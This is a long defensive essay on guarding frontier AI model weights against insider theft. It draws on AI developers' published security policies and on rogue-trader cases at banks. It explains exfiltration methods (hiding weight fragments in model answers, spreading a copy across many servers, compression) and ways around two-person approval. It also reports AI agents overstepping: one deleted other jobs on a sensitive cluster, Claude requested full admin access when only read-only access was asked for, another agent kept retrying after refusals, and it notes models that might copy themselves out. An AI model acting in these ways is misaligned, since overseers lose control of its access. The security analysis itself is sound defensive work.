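The ASL-3 standard calls for strong protection against most attackers, including criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders. It does not cover "sophisticated" insiders or insiders working for a state.

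The definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders depend on access, although the names suggest a difference in skill. A basic insider has neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. An engineer with no talent for deception would therefore be a sophisticated insider if allowed to request an hour's access.

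The employees who can request access through the two-party control system are, by definition, the insiders whom the standard does not promise to stop. They still need the key, the reason and the approval, which may well deter or catch some of them, but Anthropic has not claimed that its defences as a whole are strong enough to stop them.

Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic activated the standard the same month.

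The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons. The weapons risk that the standard addresses comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a *universal jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft. Because few employees would be able to steal the weights, theft by employees added little to the overall risk. The other risk Anthropic considered, from AI that could automate AI research, mainly involved a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft.

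The point about jailbreaks is reasonable, since a jailbreak needs no access to the company's systems and can spread quickly. The point about numbers is weaker, because one employee who stole the weights and published them would give everybody a model without safeguards, however few employees were in a position to do it.

### The 2026 risk reports

In February 2026 Anthropic stopped defining its safeguards as fixed lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid, and began publishing regular assessments of its risks. The first assessment, *Risk Report* (2026), lists ten notable controls on model weights.

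| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Egress limits | Slow down large transfers and make them easier to detect |
| Two-party approval | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights and other sensitive resources |
| Software allowlisting | Lets only approved programs run on employees' devices |
| Hardware security keys | Protect against fake login pages |
| Device authorization | Lets only approved company devices log in to systems that contain weights |
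| Storage restrictions | Prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter |
| Short sessions | Require privileged cloud users to log in again every hour |
| Network segmentation | Makes it harder for an intruder to move from one system to another |
| Central monitoring | Combines security logs and flags unusual patterns |
| Network source rules | Reject sensitive operations that come from unapproved locations |

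Most of these controls mainly target an outsider with a stolen password or infected laptop. Two-party approval, egress limits, storage restrictions and monitoring are the most relevant to an employee who already has a company device and permission to be there. Anthropic withheld part of its note on two-party approval for public safety reasons.

In February 2026 Anthropic still treated sophisticated insiders as out of scope, but it gave a different reason. In May 2025 it had argued that the risks did not warrant protection against them. Now it wrote that defending against them, and against the best state hackers, "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The second reason is more worrying because it concerns what the company is able to do, not just what it thinks necessary.

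The second Risk Report appeared on 14 August 2026. A security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that it lists ten controls and redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying the six. The redactions may keep useful information from thieves, but they also prevent outsiders from judging how well most of the controls work. Anthropic again excluded sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers, and said that no frontier model developer, itself included, could currently stop them.

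Anthropic also expected protecting its model weights to get harder. It was adding computing capacity from several providers whose security was not equally mature, and better AI was helping attackers faster than it was helping defenders. As Anthropic verified its customers more strictly and made it harder to train a rival model on Claude's answers, stealing the weights would become relatively more attractive to anyone who wanted the model without its safeguards.

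*Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary by the blogger thezvi (2026), praises Anthropic for disclosing so much but objects that its security remained at ASL-3. Anthropic had chosen that level for Opus 4 in 2025, but by the time of the commentary it had a considerably more valuable model to protect. This unreleased model, known only as Model 2, was somewhat more capable than anything the company sold. thezvi thought its theft would be extremely bad, and that it was no longer acceptable to leave state attackers out of scope.

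### Access failures that did not reach the weights

The August report also disclosed two failures on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. In the first, a few contractors at outside vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. They used the key for work they had not been assigned, and it gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks.

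The company learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the gap the same day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Nobody took any weights. An API key lets someone query a model that stays on the developer's machines, and the developer can cancel the key, but it cannot disable a copy of the weights that someone has taken.

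The second failure lasted much longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from these platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

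This failure did not involve weights either, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust controls they cannot inspect. In its February report, Anthropic had not considered the platforms a source of risk. By August the company thought there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", The Next Web reported.

In a third incident, closer to the company's most valuable systems, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the additional agents that the first one started. Staff found out when one of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company has since added controls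 that would very likely have prevented the incident, though its monitoring still does not cover all use of such clusters.

Much like an employee, the agent had a real task and legitimate access. Rules that cover only which people may access sensitive systems are incomplete once software can act in those systems on their behalf.

### Controls that would bind the chief executive

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations become stricter as models become more capable.

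Developers should guard against opportunistic theft of models that could help amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons. They would probably need security close to RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new ones.

The strictest recommendations apply once AI can automate research in important fields. For now, Anthropic assesses this only for AI research. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seemed to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In August 2026, the company judged that its models had not crossed it.

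Beyond it, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use its models to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require strong internal barriers, controls or monitoring that apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", and to the most privileged technical staff. The recommendation covers people who get around the company's rules on how its models may be used, not only those who copy weights. Someone who could move the weights elsewhere would escape all of those rules, so the recommendation would be hard to meet without also controlling who can move them.

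Anthropic's recommendation for the future goes well beyond its ASL-3 standard because it covers the person who runs the company. In 2025 the standard did not cover an engineer who could request an hour's access.

However, Anthropic does not promise to meet the recommendation on its own. It argues that if one careful company paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. It now makes firmer commitments only in certain situations. If it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development until it could make the safety case. If all its leading competitors had strong safeguards, it would match them or delay.

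The argument about competition is more persuasive for some measures than for others. A company that paused training for a long time could lose its lead. Requiring the chief executive to get a second person's approval before accessing the weights would cost very little, and rivals would gain nothing from it. Defending against a determined state is expensive, but Anthropic puts both measures under the same threshold.

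The company's own plan for that threshold does include a step towards watching insiders. In what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, the company would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. It also planned to fund ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and had launched them by April 2026.

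Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, are normally told afterwards. They must approve the decision in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other developers' risks are as bad or worse.

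This arrangement has some checks. The board must approve changes to the policy, staff can report violations anonymously, and about once a year an outside reviewer examines whether the company followed its main procedures. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of the report itself, but it had not done so by August.

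### A draft standard for the highest level

Anthropic's strictest recommendation points to roughly SL4, one level below the top of RAND's scale. In 2026 the SL5 Task Force published a draft standard for the top level, SL5. The draft calls for dual authorization of critical operations, the physical presence of two people for some work, and physical limits on bandwidth.

The last of these, a physical limit, differs from Anthropic's published egress controls, which work at the network level. The equipment itself sets this limit, so an administrator could not raise it by changing a setting. Requiring two people to be present also adds a check that on-screen approval lacks, because a colleague in the room can see what happens after permission is granted.

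The draft is version 0.1, and no developer has to follow it. For now, it is mainly useful for giving companies something specific to dispute, because RAND's description of the top level mostly describes the attacker.

### Staff at cloud providers

Anthropic offers its main models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These three companies own or operate machines on which Claude runs, and they also develop their own AI.

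A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that the company is probably in breach of its own policy. Under the policy's ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams. The post argues that this must include protection against theft by Google, Microsoft and Amazon, because Anthropic uses their machines and they could have such teams. It concludes that Anthropic probably lacks that protection.

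One reply from Anthropic's side was that the May 2025 amendment had put this threat out of scope. On that view, people at a cloud provider who can access the systems that process weights are sophisticated insiders, like Anthropic's own engineers.

Critics found this reply hard to accept. It seemed to mean that if the head of a rival company copied Claude's weights to a personal computer, the theft would fall outside Anthropic's security standard. They distinguished permission to run a model on a machine from permission to move its weights to another one. A provider needs the first to do its job, but would be stealing if it moved the weights. They also thought the reply would exclude hundreds of people from the standard, many of them outside Anthropic and with interests opposed to the company's, and that few readers of the policy would have noticed.

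Another participant read the policy differently. The policy discusses insiders in a footnote to "internal employees", one of the groups it covers, which suggests that insiders are Anthropic's own staff. Cloud providers would then be outside partners, which have a separate requirement. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats, audit logs, code review by more than one person, and approval of access for model deployments.

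The second reading fits the text better, but it requires more of Anthropic. If provider staff are not insiders, the exclusion for sophisticated insiders does not apply to them, and the promise about corporate espionage does. Anthropic would have to show that its partners' controls would hold against the partners' own employees. The controls may well hold, since large cloud companies have strong commercial reasons not to be caught stealing from a customer. But the public can see only a list of required controls, and the August report's remark about uneven security among providers is a reason for doubt.

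Anthropic could settle the dispute on paper by adding a sentence to its policy that states which category a cloud provider's administrators belong to.

### What other developers publish

The other large developers publish less about weight security, and they describe different things, which makes it hard to rank them.

OpenAI's 2024 post describes actual controls, including the approval rule, whereas Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets security targets. Its February 2025 version matched dangerous capabilities to RAND's levels, from SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. It also argued that one company's security does much less good if others do not adopt similar measures, an argument Anthropic made a year later.

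Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, Meta would not release a model that reached the "high" risk threshold and would limit access to a core research team. At the "critical" threshold, it would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. Meta has released the weights of many of its models to the public, and those weights no longer need protection from theft.

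xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, names an attacker. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it stated that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated attacker not backed by a state from stealing critical information about its models. That is a claim about results, with little public detail that would let anyone test it.

A company could meet any one of these descriptions and fail another. Requiring two approvals is not enough to meet SL3, and a small team with access could still include a thief. RAND's levels are the closest thing to a common scale, but similar labels can cover different threats. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, including disgruntled employees, while Anthropic's ASL-3 does not cover insiders with access to the relevant systems.

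### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This wording covers insiders, including those who have access to the weights.

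The law lets developers choose their own controls. It does not require two approvals or limits on outbound data transfers, but a company must follow the framework it publishes, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic addresses this law in a document separate from its risk reports.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, including theft of weights that results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft before anyone was hurt might therefore have no duty to report it under that category, although a warning would be most useful then.

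The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and for the physical infrastructure they run on. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Companies that sign it must set a security goal that specifies which attackers, including insiders, they intend to stop.

The code is more specific than SB 53 about what this involves. It lists background checks for staff and contractors who could gain access to unreleased weights, training in recognising and reporting insider threats, and isolation of models to reduce the risk that one copies itself out. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aims.

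Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that its security is adequate. For signatories, the requirement to plan for insiders is hard to reconcile with a standard that excludes the employees closest to the weights. Under its policy, Anthropic will address stricter legal requirements in separate documents.

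## Which banking lessons apply to moving model weights

Banks caught most of their rogue traders late, but catching them still saved money, because the bank could close the hidden position and stop the loss from growing. Barings, for example, could have avoided most of its loss by discovering the position two months earlier. A developer gains much less by discovering a theft of model weights two months earlier, because the thief already has the whole file and can run it or pass it on.

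Approval beforehand therefore matters more for moving weights than for trades. The nearest banking equivalent to moving weights is making a payment or issuing a guarantee. Once Punjab National Bank's branch had sent a SWIFT message, for example, the bank owed the money whatever its ledger showed. The main proposals for protecting weights draw on computer security and government rules for secret material, not on bank losses, so the parallels with particular banks are inferences, as are most of the calculations.

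Late discovery still has some value. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes thefts by speed. Some finish before anyone can intervene, some take days or weeks, which gives security staff time to respond, and some take months or years, by which time the stolen model may be obsolete. Obsolescence reduces a model's commercial value, but a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after a better one comes out.

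### Finding a second record

A bank can catch a false trade record by phoning the other party to the trade, as happened at Allfirst. That check doesn't work for stolen model weights, because the only outsiders who know about the copy are the thief and any customer of the thief. A count of the bonds at Daiwa would have come up short, but counting wouldn't reveal a copied model because the original stays where it was.

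The developer therefore has to create a second record itself, and keep it away from the people it is meant to check.

| Record | What it can show | Who should be unable to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Data counts from network equipment | How much data left, and where it went | Anyone who can request access to weights |
| A cloud provider's access logs | Which account read the files | The developer's own staff |
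| Hardware attestation | Which software an AI chip started with | Administrators of the machine that houses the chip |
| Replays on a separate server | Whether the model's answers are ones it should have given | Whoever runs the main servers |

*Attestation* is a cryptographic proof of a machine's identity and state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the draft standard for RAND's highest security level, would require it of chips that handle the most sensitive weights. The chip measures its software as it starts up and signs the result with a key built in by the manufacturer. A remote computer can check the signature without trusting the machine around the chip. A valid signature shows that the chip is running approved software, but not whether the person using it is honest. Current chips also fall short of the draft's requirements, and their makers generally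 do not promise protection against physical attack.

Someone who controls the computers that answer customers could also steal the weights in a less obvious way, by hiding pieces of them in ordinary-looking answers. To detect this, Rinberg and colleagues propose sending the same questions to a separate, isolated server and checking whether the original answers are plausible for that model.

These records are useful only if somebody compares them with a list of what the company approved. If the approved transfers out of a secure cluster on Tuesday total 40 gigabytes but the network equipment counts 1,040, the extra terabyte is a break, and a clerk can see it without knowing anything about AI. The clerk should then ask someone other than the engineer who made the transfer, because Kerviel could explain away almost any discrepancy at Société Générale.

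A cloud provider's logs protect well against theft by the developer's employees but poorly against theft by the provider's own, who may be able to alter them. The reverse is true of the developer's logs. If the two companies keep separate records and compare them regularly, a thief at one would need help from someone at the other, or a way to break into its systems, to hide the theft.

### Outgoing data as the equivalent of margin

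Outgoing data resembles the margin that Leeson had to pay at Barings, because a false reason may persuade an approver but doesn't reduce the amount that has to be sent.

A hardware egress limit has one advantage over a margin call: it doesn't rely on people to notice a problem and act on it. Barings' managers kept paying margin calls despite their doubts, whereas the hardware cap that Thiergart and colleagues propose would work "even if attempts go undetected".

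The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the rate. A one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits.

| Total outgoing rate | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | About 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | About 9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | About 93 days |

The bank cases suggest how much time a company needs to act on a warning. Société Générale's finance staff pressed Kerviel for three days before a manager went to his desk. A thief copying model weights at 10 megabits a second would have a third of the file in that time. At UBS, the July balance sheet check ended with a large break still open, and the fraud was discovered 34 days later. In 34 days, the thief could make three complete copies at 10 megabits a second, or 37 per cent of one at 1 megabit a second.

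The times in the table are for a single cap on all routes combined. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server had its own limit of 1 megabit a second, the total would be 10 gigabits a second, and a thief could copy the whole model in 13 minutes. A thief could also compress the weights to a quarter of their size, probably with some loss of quality, which would cut the time at the lowest rate from 93 days to 23.

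A low cap is also hard to combine with serving customers. In another example from Rinberg and colleagues, a one-terabyte model sends out 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day, so a thief who could use all of that traffic could steal the model in about a day. In their tests on a much smaller model, checking the answers cut the share of traffic a thief could use to less than half a per cent. At that rate, the theft would take more than 200 days. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) point out in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that such checks can limit theft by this route but cannot rule it out, because a server has to send answers.

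Developers should record outgoing data by job and by person as well as in total, because Société Générale's combined margin payments hid Kerviel's share. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. Under the draft standard, large transfers between secure sites go by encrypted disk, so handling those disks should require a second person and a separate record.

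### What a second approval is worth

Two-person approval helps by an amount that depends mostly on how carefully the second person looks. A simple formula gives the expected number of thefts a year:

N × p × (c + (1 − c) × r)

Here N is the number of people with access, and p is the chance that any one of them attempts a theft in a given year. c is the chance that the approver is an accomplice, and r is the chance that an honest approver approves the request.

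Suppose 500 people have access, and p and c are both 0.001. With no approver, the company should expect 0.5 thefts a year, or one every two years. If honest approvers approve a fifth of bad requests, the expected number falls to about 0.10 a year, or one every ten years. If they approve only one in a hundred, it falls to about 0.0055, or one every 180 years.

These inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any company, but they show which changes would reduce the risk. When r is 0.2, eliminating collusion barely reduces it, so a company worried about collusion should first find out whether its approvers read the requests. Cutting the number of people with access from 500 to 50 reduces the risk tenfold, however careful the approvers are.

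The formula assumes that the approver's honesty and care do not depend on who is asking, that each thief tries only once, and that there is no way around the approval. If these assumptions are wrong, the true risk is usually higher. The formula also leaves out deterrence, which lowers the risk because some people will not attempt a theft if they know a colleague will see the request.

Letting people choose their own approver violates the first assumption. *Multi-party approval with JIT Access 1.2* (2023) describes a tool for temporary access to cloud systems that requires only one approval, from a colleague the employee picks from a list. Suppose nine of ten colleagues would approve 1 per cent of bad requests and the tenth would approve half. The formula would then give 0.03 thefts a year if the software assigned approvers at random, but 0.25 if thieves always picked the careless one.

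Letting people choose their own approver also makes collusion easier. If each of 20 possible approvers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to help a thief, the chance that at least one would help is about 2 per cent. Software should therefore assign the approver. Thiergart and colleagues would also require at least one person with the highest level of vetting to take part in any operation on the weights.

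### How carefully people approve

There is little direct evidence on approvals for moving weights, but researchers have studied similar decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test. Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user's permission before running a command. In the middle of a coding session, the researchers replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

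The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts with an automated check. A security engineer who guards a company's most valuable files would surely be more careful, but the decline with repetition is harder to dismiss because engineers also get bored. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them. Most of the requests are probably harmless, but the difference suggests that people check more carefully when they have something substantial to judge.

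The information an approver sees also affects the decision. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an AI agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55.0 per cent of the bad requests, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who saw the exact action, the original instructions and a summary of how earlier steps led to the request. The better-informed group took a median of 33 seconds instead of 16 and also rejected a few more legitimate requests. Most of the improvement came from having more information, and the extra benefit of organising it well was statistically uncertain.

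In one of their scenarios, an agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the agent has filled the report with data that the user told it not to share. Something similar could happen with weights if an engineer has permission both to load a model onto a test cluster and to send test results out of it. An approver who sees only "send test results" can't tell that the results file contains the model.

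Written rules do not remove the need for careful decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) let one group of participants set standing rules for an AI agent, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent asked for approval. The agent then carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, and the participants had personally approved 133 of them.

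Hospitals have required second checks for decades. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses in a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses. In 92.5 per cent of these cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, and only 1.0 per cent of the checks were independent. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors.

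Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it. This may be because they picked the doses that worried them, or because nurses who volunteer for a check take it seriously. An observational study cannot separate these explanations. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, describes the required second check as "performative at best". One nurse asked why anybody should repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts.

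An approver who reads only the engineer's stated reason is in much the same position as the second nurse. To check independently, the approver would look up the job in the project plan and see how much data it needs before reading the engineer's explanation.

Putting the measured rates into the formula, with the other numbers unchanged, gives a sense of the range.

| Chance of waving a bad request through | Basis | Expected thefts a year |
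|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Illustration of a careful approver | 0.0055 |
| 0.20 | Illustration of a fairly careless one | 0.10 |
| 0.24 | Hossain and colleagues, fullest information | 0.12 |
| 0.55 | Hossain and colleagues, short description | 0.28 |
| 0.86 | Anthropic's testers | 0.43 |
| 1.00 | No effective check | 0.50 |

The measured rates come from people supervising software, so a company should not treat them as forecasts for human insiders. A real insider could do worse or better than the agents in these tests. Colleagues may be more alert to an odd request from a person, but the person can also write a convincing reason and mention a deadline.

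A company can measure how often its own approvers approve requests they should refuse by sending them fake ones. If they refuse all of 100 realistic fakes, the true rate is probably below 3 per cent. The tests would also keep approvers alert, which is hard when real thefts are so rare. If 500 people each made one request a week, approvers would handle 26,000 a year. Under the assumptions above, only one in 52,000 would be an attempted theft, so an approver could approve every request for an entire career and never be wrong.

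### Who the approver is

At Allfirst, Rusnak made back-office staff fear for their jobs, and at UBS some of the checkers hoped to become traders. AI developers face both problems. A junior engineer will find it hard to refuse a famous researcher or the chief executive, and an approver on the same team as the requester wants the same training run to finish on time.

Studies of nurses support this. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that junior nurses hesitated to ask senior ones for a check, partly for fear of seeming to question their expertise. In a Malaysian newborn intensive care unit, second checks of drug calculations fell from 79.3 per cent of doses to 4.7 per cent, even though managers had retrained the nurses and issued a standard procedure. The main reasons were that no second nurse was free and that nurses did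 not want to interrupt busy colleagues.

An American children's hospital had more success getting staff to check the settings on its drug pumps. It added the check to the pause that staff already took before a procedure, and gave them regular feedback. The share of checks completed rose from zero to 90 per cent, and the checks caught four errors before they reached a patient.

For weights, this suggests that approvers should work outside the research teams, have time set aside for the job, and report to someone whose bonus does not depend on a release date. They also need to understand what they are approving. Google treats code review as a form of multi-party authorization and warns that it can turn into rubber-stamping if the reviewer does not understand the change. Banks had trouble hiring clerks who understood options, whereas an AI developer already has plenty of people who understand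 weights, though most of them work in research.

### Exceptions and cancelled requests

When Anthropic introduced two-party control in May 2025, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work still to do. Every company has exceptions, for example when an old system does not support the approval software or an engineer has to fix a fault at night, but a few can undo most of the benefit.

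In the earlier example of 500 people, careful approvers approve one bad request in a hundred. If 50 of the 500 can bypass approval, expected thefts rise tenfold, from 0.0055 to 0.055 a year. Each exception should therefore have an owner and an expiry date, and someone outside the team that benefits should review the list.

An engineer who isn't allowed to read a file directly might also get around the rule by writing software that reads it. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how the company guards against this for user data. Code must meet Google's standards for review and change management before it can access the data, which makes it harder for one employee to get the data alone. AI developers can apply the same requirement to any program that loads weights.

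Cancelled requests also deserve attention, because an approval system can have the same gap that Kerviel exploited with his cancelled trades. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions*, a guide for administrators of its office software, describes a system in which requesters can cancel their own requests, though both sides can still see past requests. Allowing this is sensible because people make mistakes, but a thief could withdraw a request as soon as an approver asks a question, and try again later with someone else.

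Being able to take a refused request to another approver raises a thief's chance of success. If each approver accepts a fifth of bad requests, a thief who can try five approvers has a 67 per cent chance of success. If each accepts one in a hundred, the chance is about 5 per cent. Approvers should see a requester's earlier refused and cancelled requests, and someone should count these each month, as the British regulator suggested in 2008 for cancelled trades.

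### Enforced leave and outside inspection

Enforced leave is one of the cheapest controls in banking, but it does little to prevent the theft of model weights. It exposes frauds that the perpetrator must constantly maintain, whereas a thief who has finished copying a model doesn't need to do anything more to sustain the theft.

Mandatory leave could still interrupt a slow theft. At 1 megabit a second, a transfer takes three months, and if permission expires every few hours, the thief has to keep requesting it. Two weeks without access would stop the requests, and a colleague who took over the work might notice a suspicious transfer. However, software left on a forgotten server could keep running while the engineer was away. Rotating the approvers is probably more useful than requiring engineers to take leave.

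Outside inspection is more valuable, but the examiners who missed Daiwa's losses relied largely on the bank's own books. AI security inspectors should therefore test the controls directly, for example by trying to move a harmless file the size of a model out of the secure area. Thiergart and colleagues keep NIST's requirement for regular tests of this kind.

Their draft is weaker on who should inspect. A company's own security chief, or the site manager, would certify that a building meets the standard. The draft leaves open whether such self-certification means much compared with government accreditation. The bank cases suggest it would not be enough. When UBS checked its own defences in 2010, it missed Adoboli's hidden trades. Anthropic reported that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its early design, which is some evidence that outside review helps.

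Published inquiries are the part of the banking system that AI developers most lack. Outsiders can learn from the failures at Barings, Allfirst and Société Générale because investigators described what each clerk saw and did next. Those reports appeared after the event, when the banks could repair the faults described. A developer could publish a similar report after a serious failure, even if nobody had taken any weights. It could delay the report and delete some details to avoid publishing a working guide to its defences.

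### The cost to research

Two-person approval takes little of the approver's time. The double-checks in the children's hospital took 6.4 minutes each on average. At that rate, 26,000 requests a year would take about 2,800 hours, or less than six hours a year for each of the 500 people. Waiting for an approver who is asleep or in a meeting could take much longer, and could tempt staff to work around the rule.

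The strictest controls are far more disruptive. Under the draft standard, nobody could write and run code interactively in the areas that hold the weights, because all code there would have to be tested and signed first. The cap on outgoing data could also make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could instead exchange updates once a day on physical disks. A developer racing its competitors would be reluctant to accept this, and the task force lists it as an unsolved problem.

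Giving people fewer reasons to request access is a better way to save time. Google aims to remove direct human access to its production systems and have staff use tools that make only predictable, controlled changes. A researcher who wants to know how a model behaves can often send it questions through such a tool without accessing the weights file. Fewer people then have access, and the remaining requests are rare enough for someone to read properly.

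### AI agents that request or approve access

AI agents now do much of the work that requires access, and they can request it far more often than people do. They can also request too much. When someone at Anthropic told Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, it tried to assign a role with full administrative control, but an automated check stopped it. A refusal may not stop an agent from trying again. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee described an agent that kept trying other approaches after several refusals.

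The case for using software as the approver is that it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, and did as well late in a session as early on. Requiring approval from both the software and the tester would have blocked 943, only six more.

For weights, though, a second approver is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. An agent that requests access and a program that approves it may run on the same model, and a document that misleads one could mislead both. An insider could also test different wordings of a request in private until one worked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. An automated check should therefore be able to refuse a request for weights, but its approval should not replace a person's. An agent that the requester controls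 should not count as the second party.

Thiergart and colleagues treat AI models that might try to copy themselves out of a system as a distinct kind of insider threat. Their draft does not yet include measures specific to this threat, though limits on outgoing data would apply to a model as much as to a person.

### The lessons compared

| Banking lesson | Verdict | What it means for weights |
|---|---|---|
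| Check explanations with someone other than the person who gave them | Applies | Look up the job and the data counts before accepting a reason |
| Give checkers independence, status and enough knowledge | Applies | Use approvers outside the research team, and let software assign them |
| Track exceptions and cancellations | Applies | Give every exception an expiry date, and count withdrawn requests |
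| Keep a record that the person under scrutiny cannot change | Applies | Store network and access logs out of reach of people who can request weights |
| Require approval before the act | Applies with changes | It matters more than in trading, because nobody can reverse a copy |
| Confirm trades with the other party | Applies with changes | No honest other party exists, so compare approvals with network counts |
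| Question unexplained margin calls | Applies with changes | Measure outgoing data, and cap the total in hardware |
| Invite outside inspectors and publish inquiries | Applies with changes | Test the controls directly, and delay or edit what could help a thief |
| Make staff take two weeks away | Mostly does not apply | A finished theft needs no upkeep, though leave may interrupt a slow one |
| Count the assets to see what is missing | Does not apply | The original stays in place after a theft |
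| Close the position to stop the loss | Does not apply | The developer cannot recall the copy |
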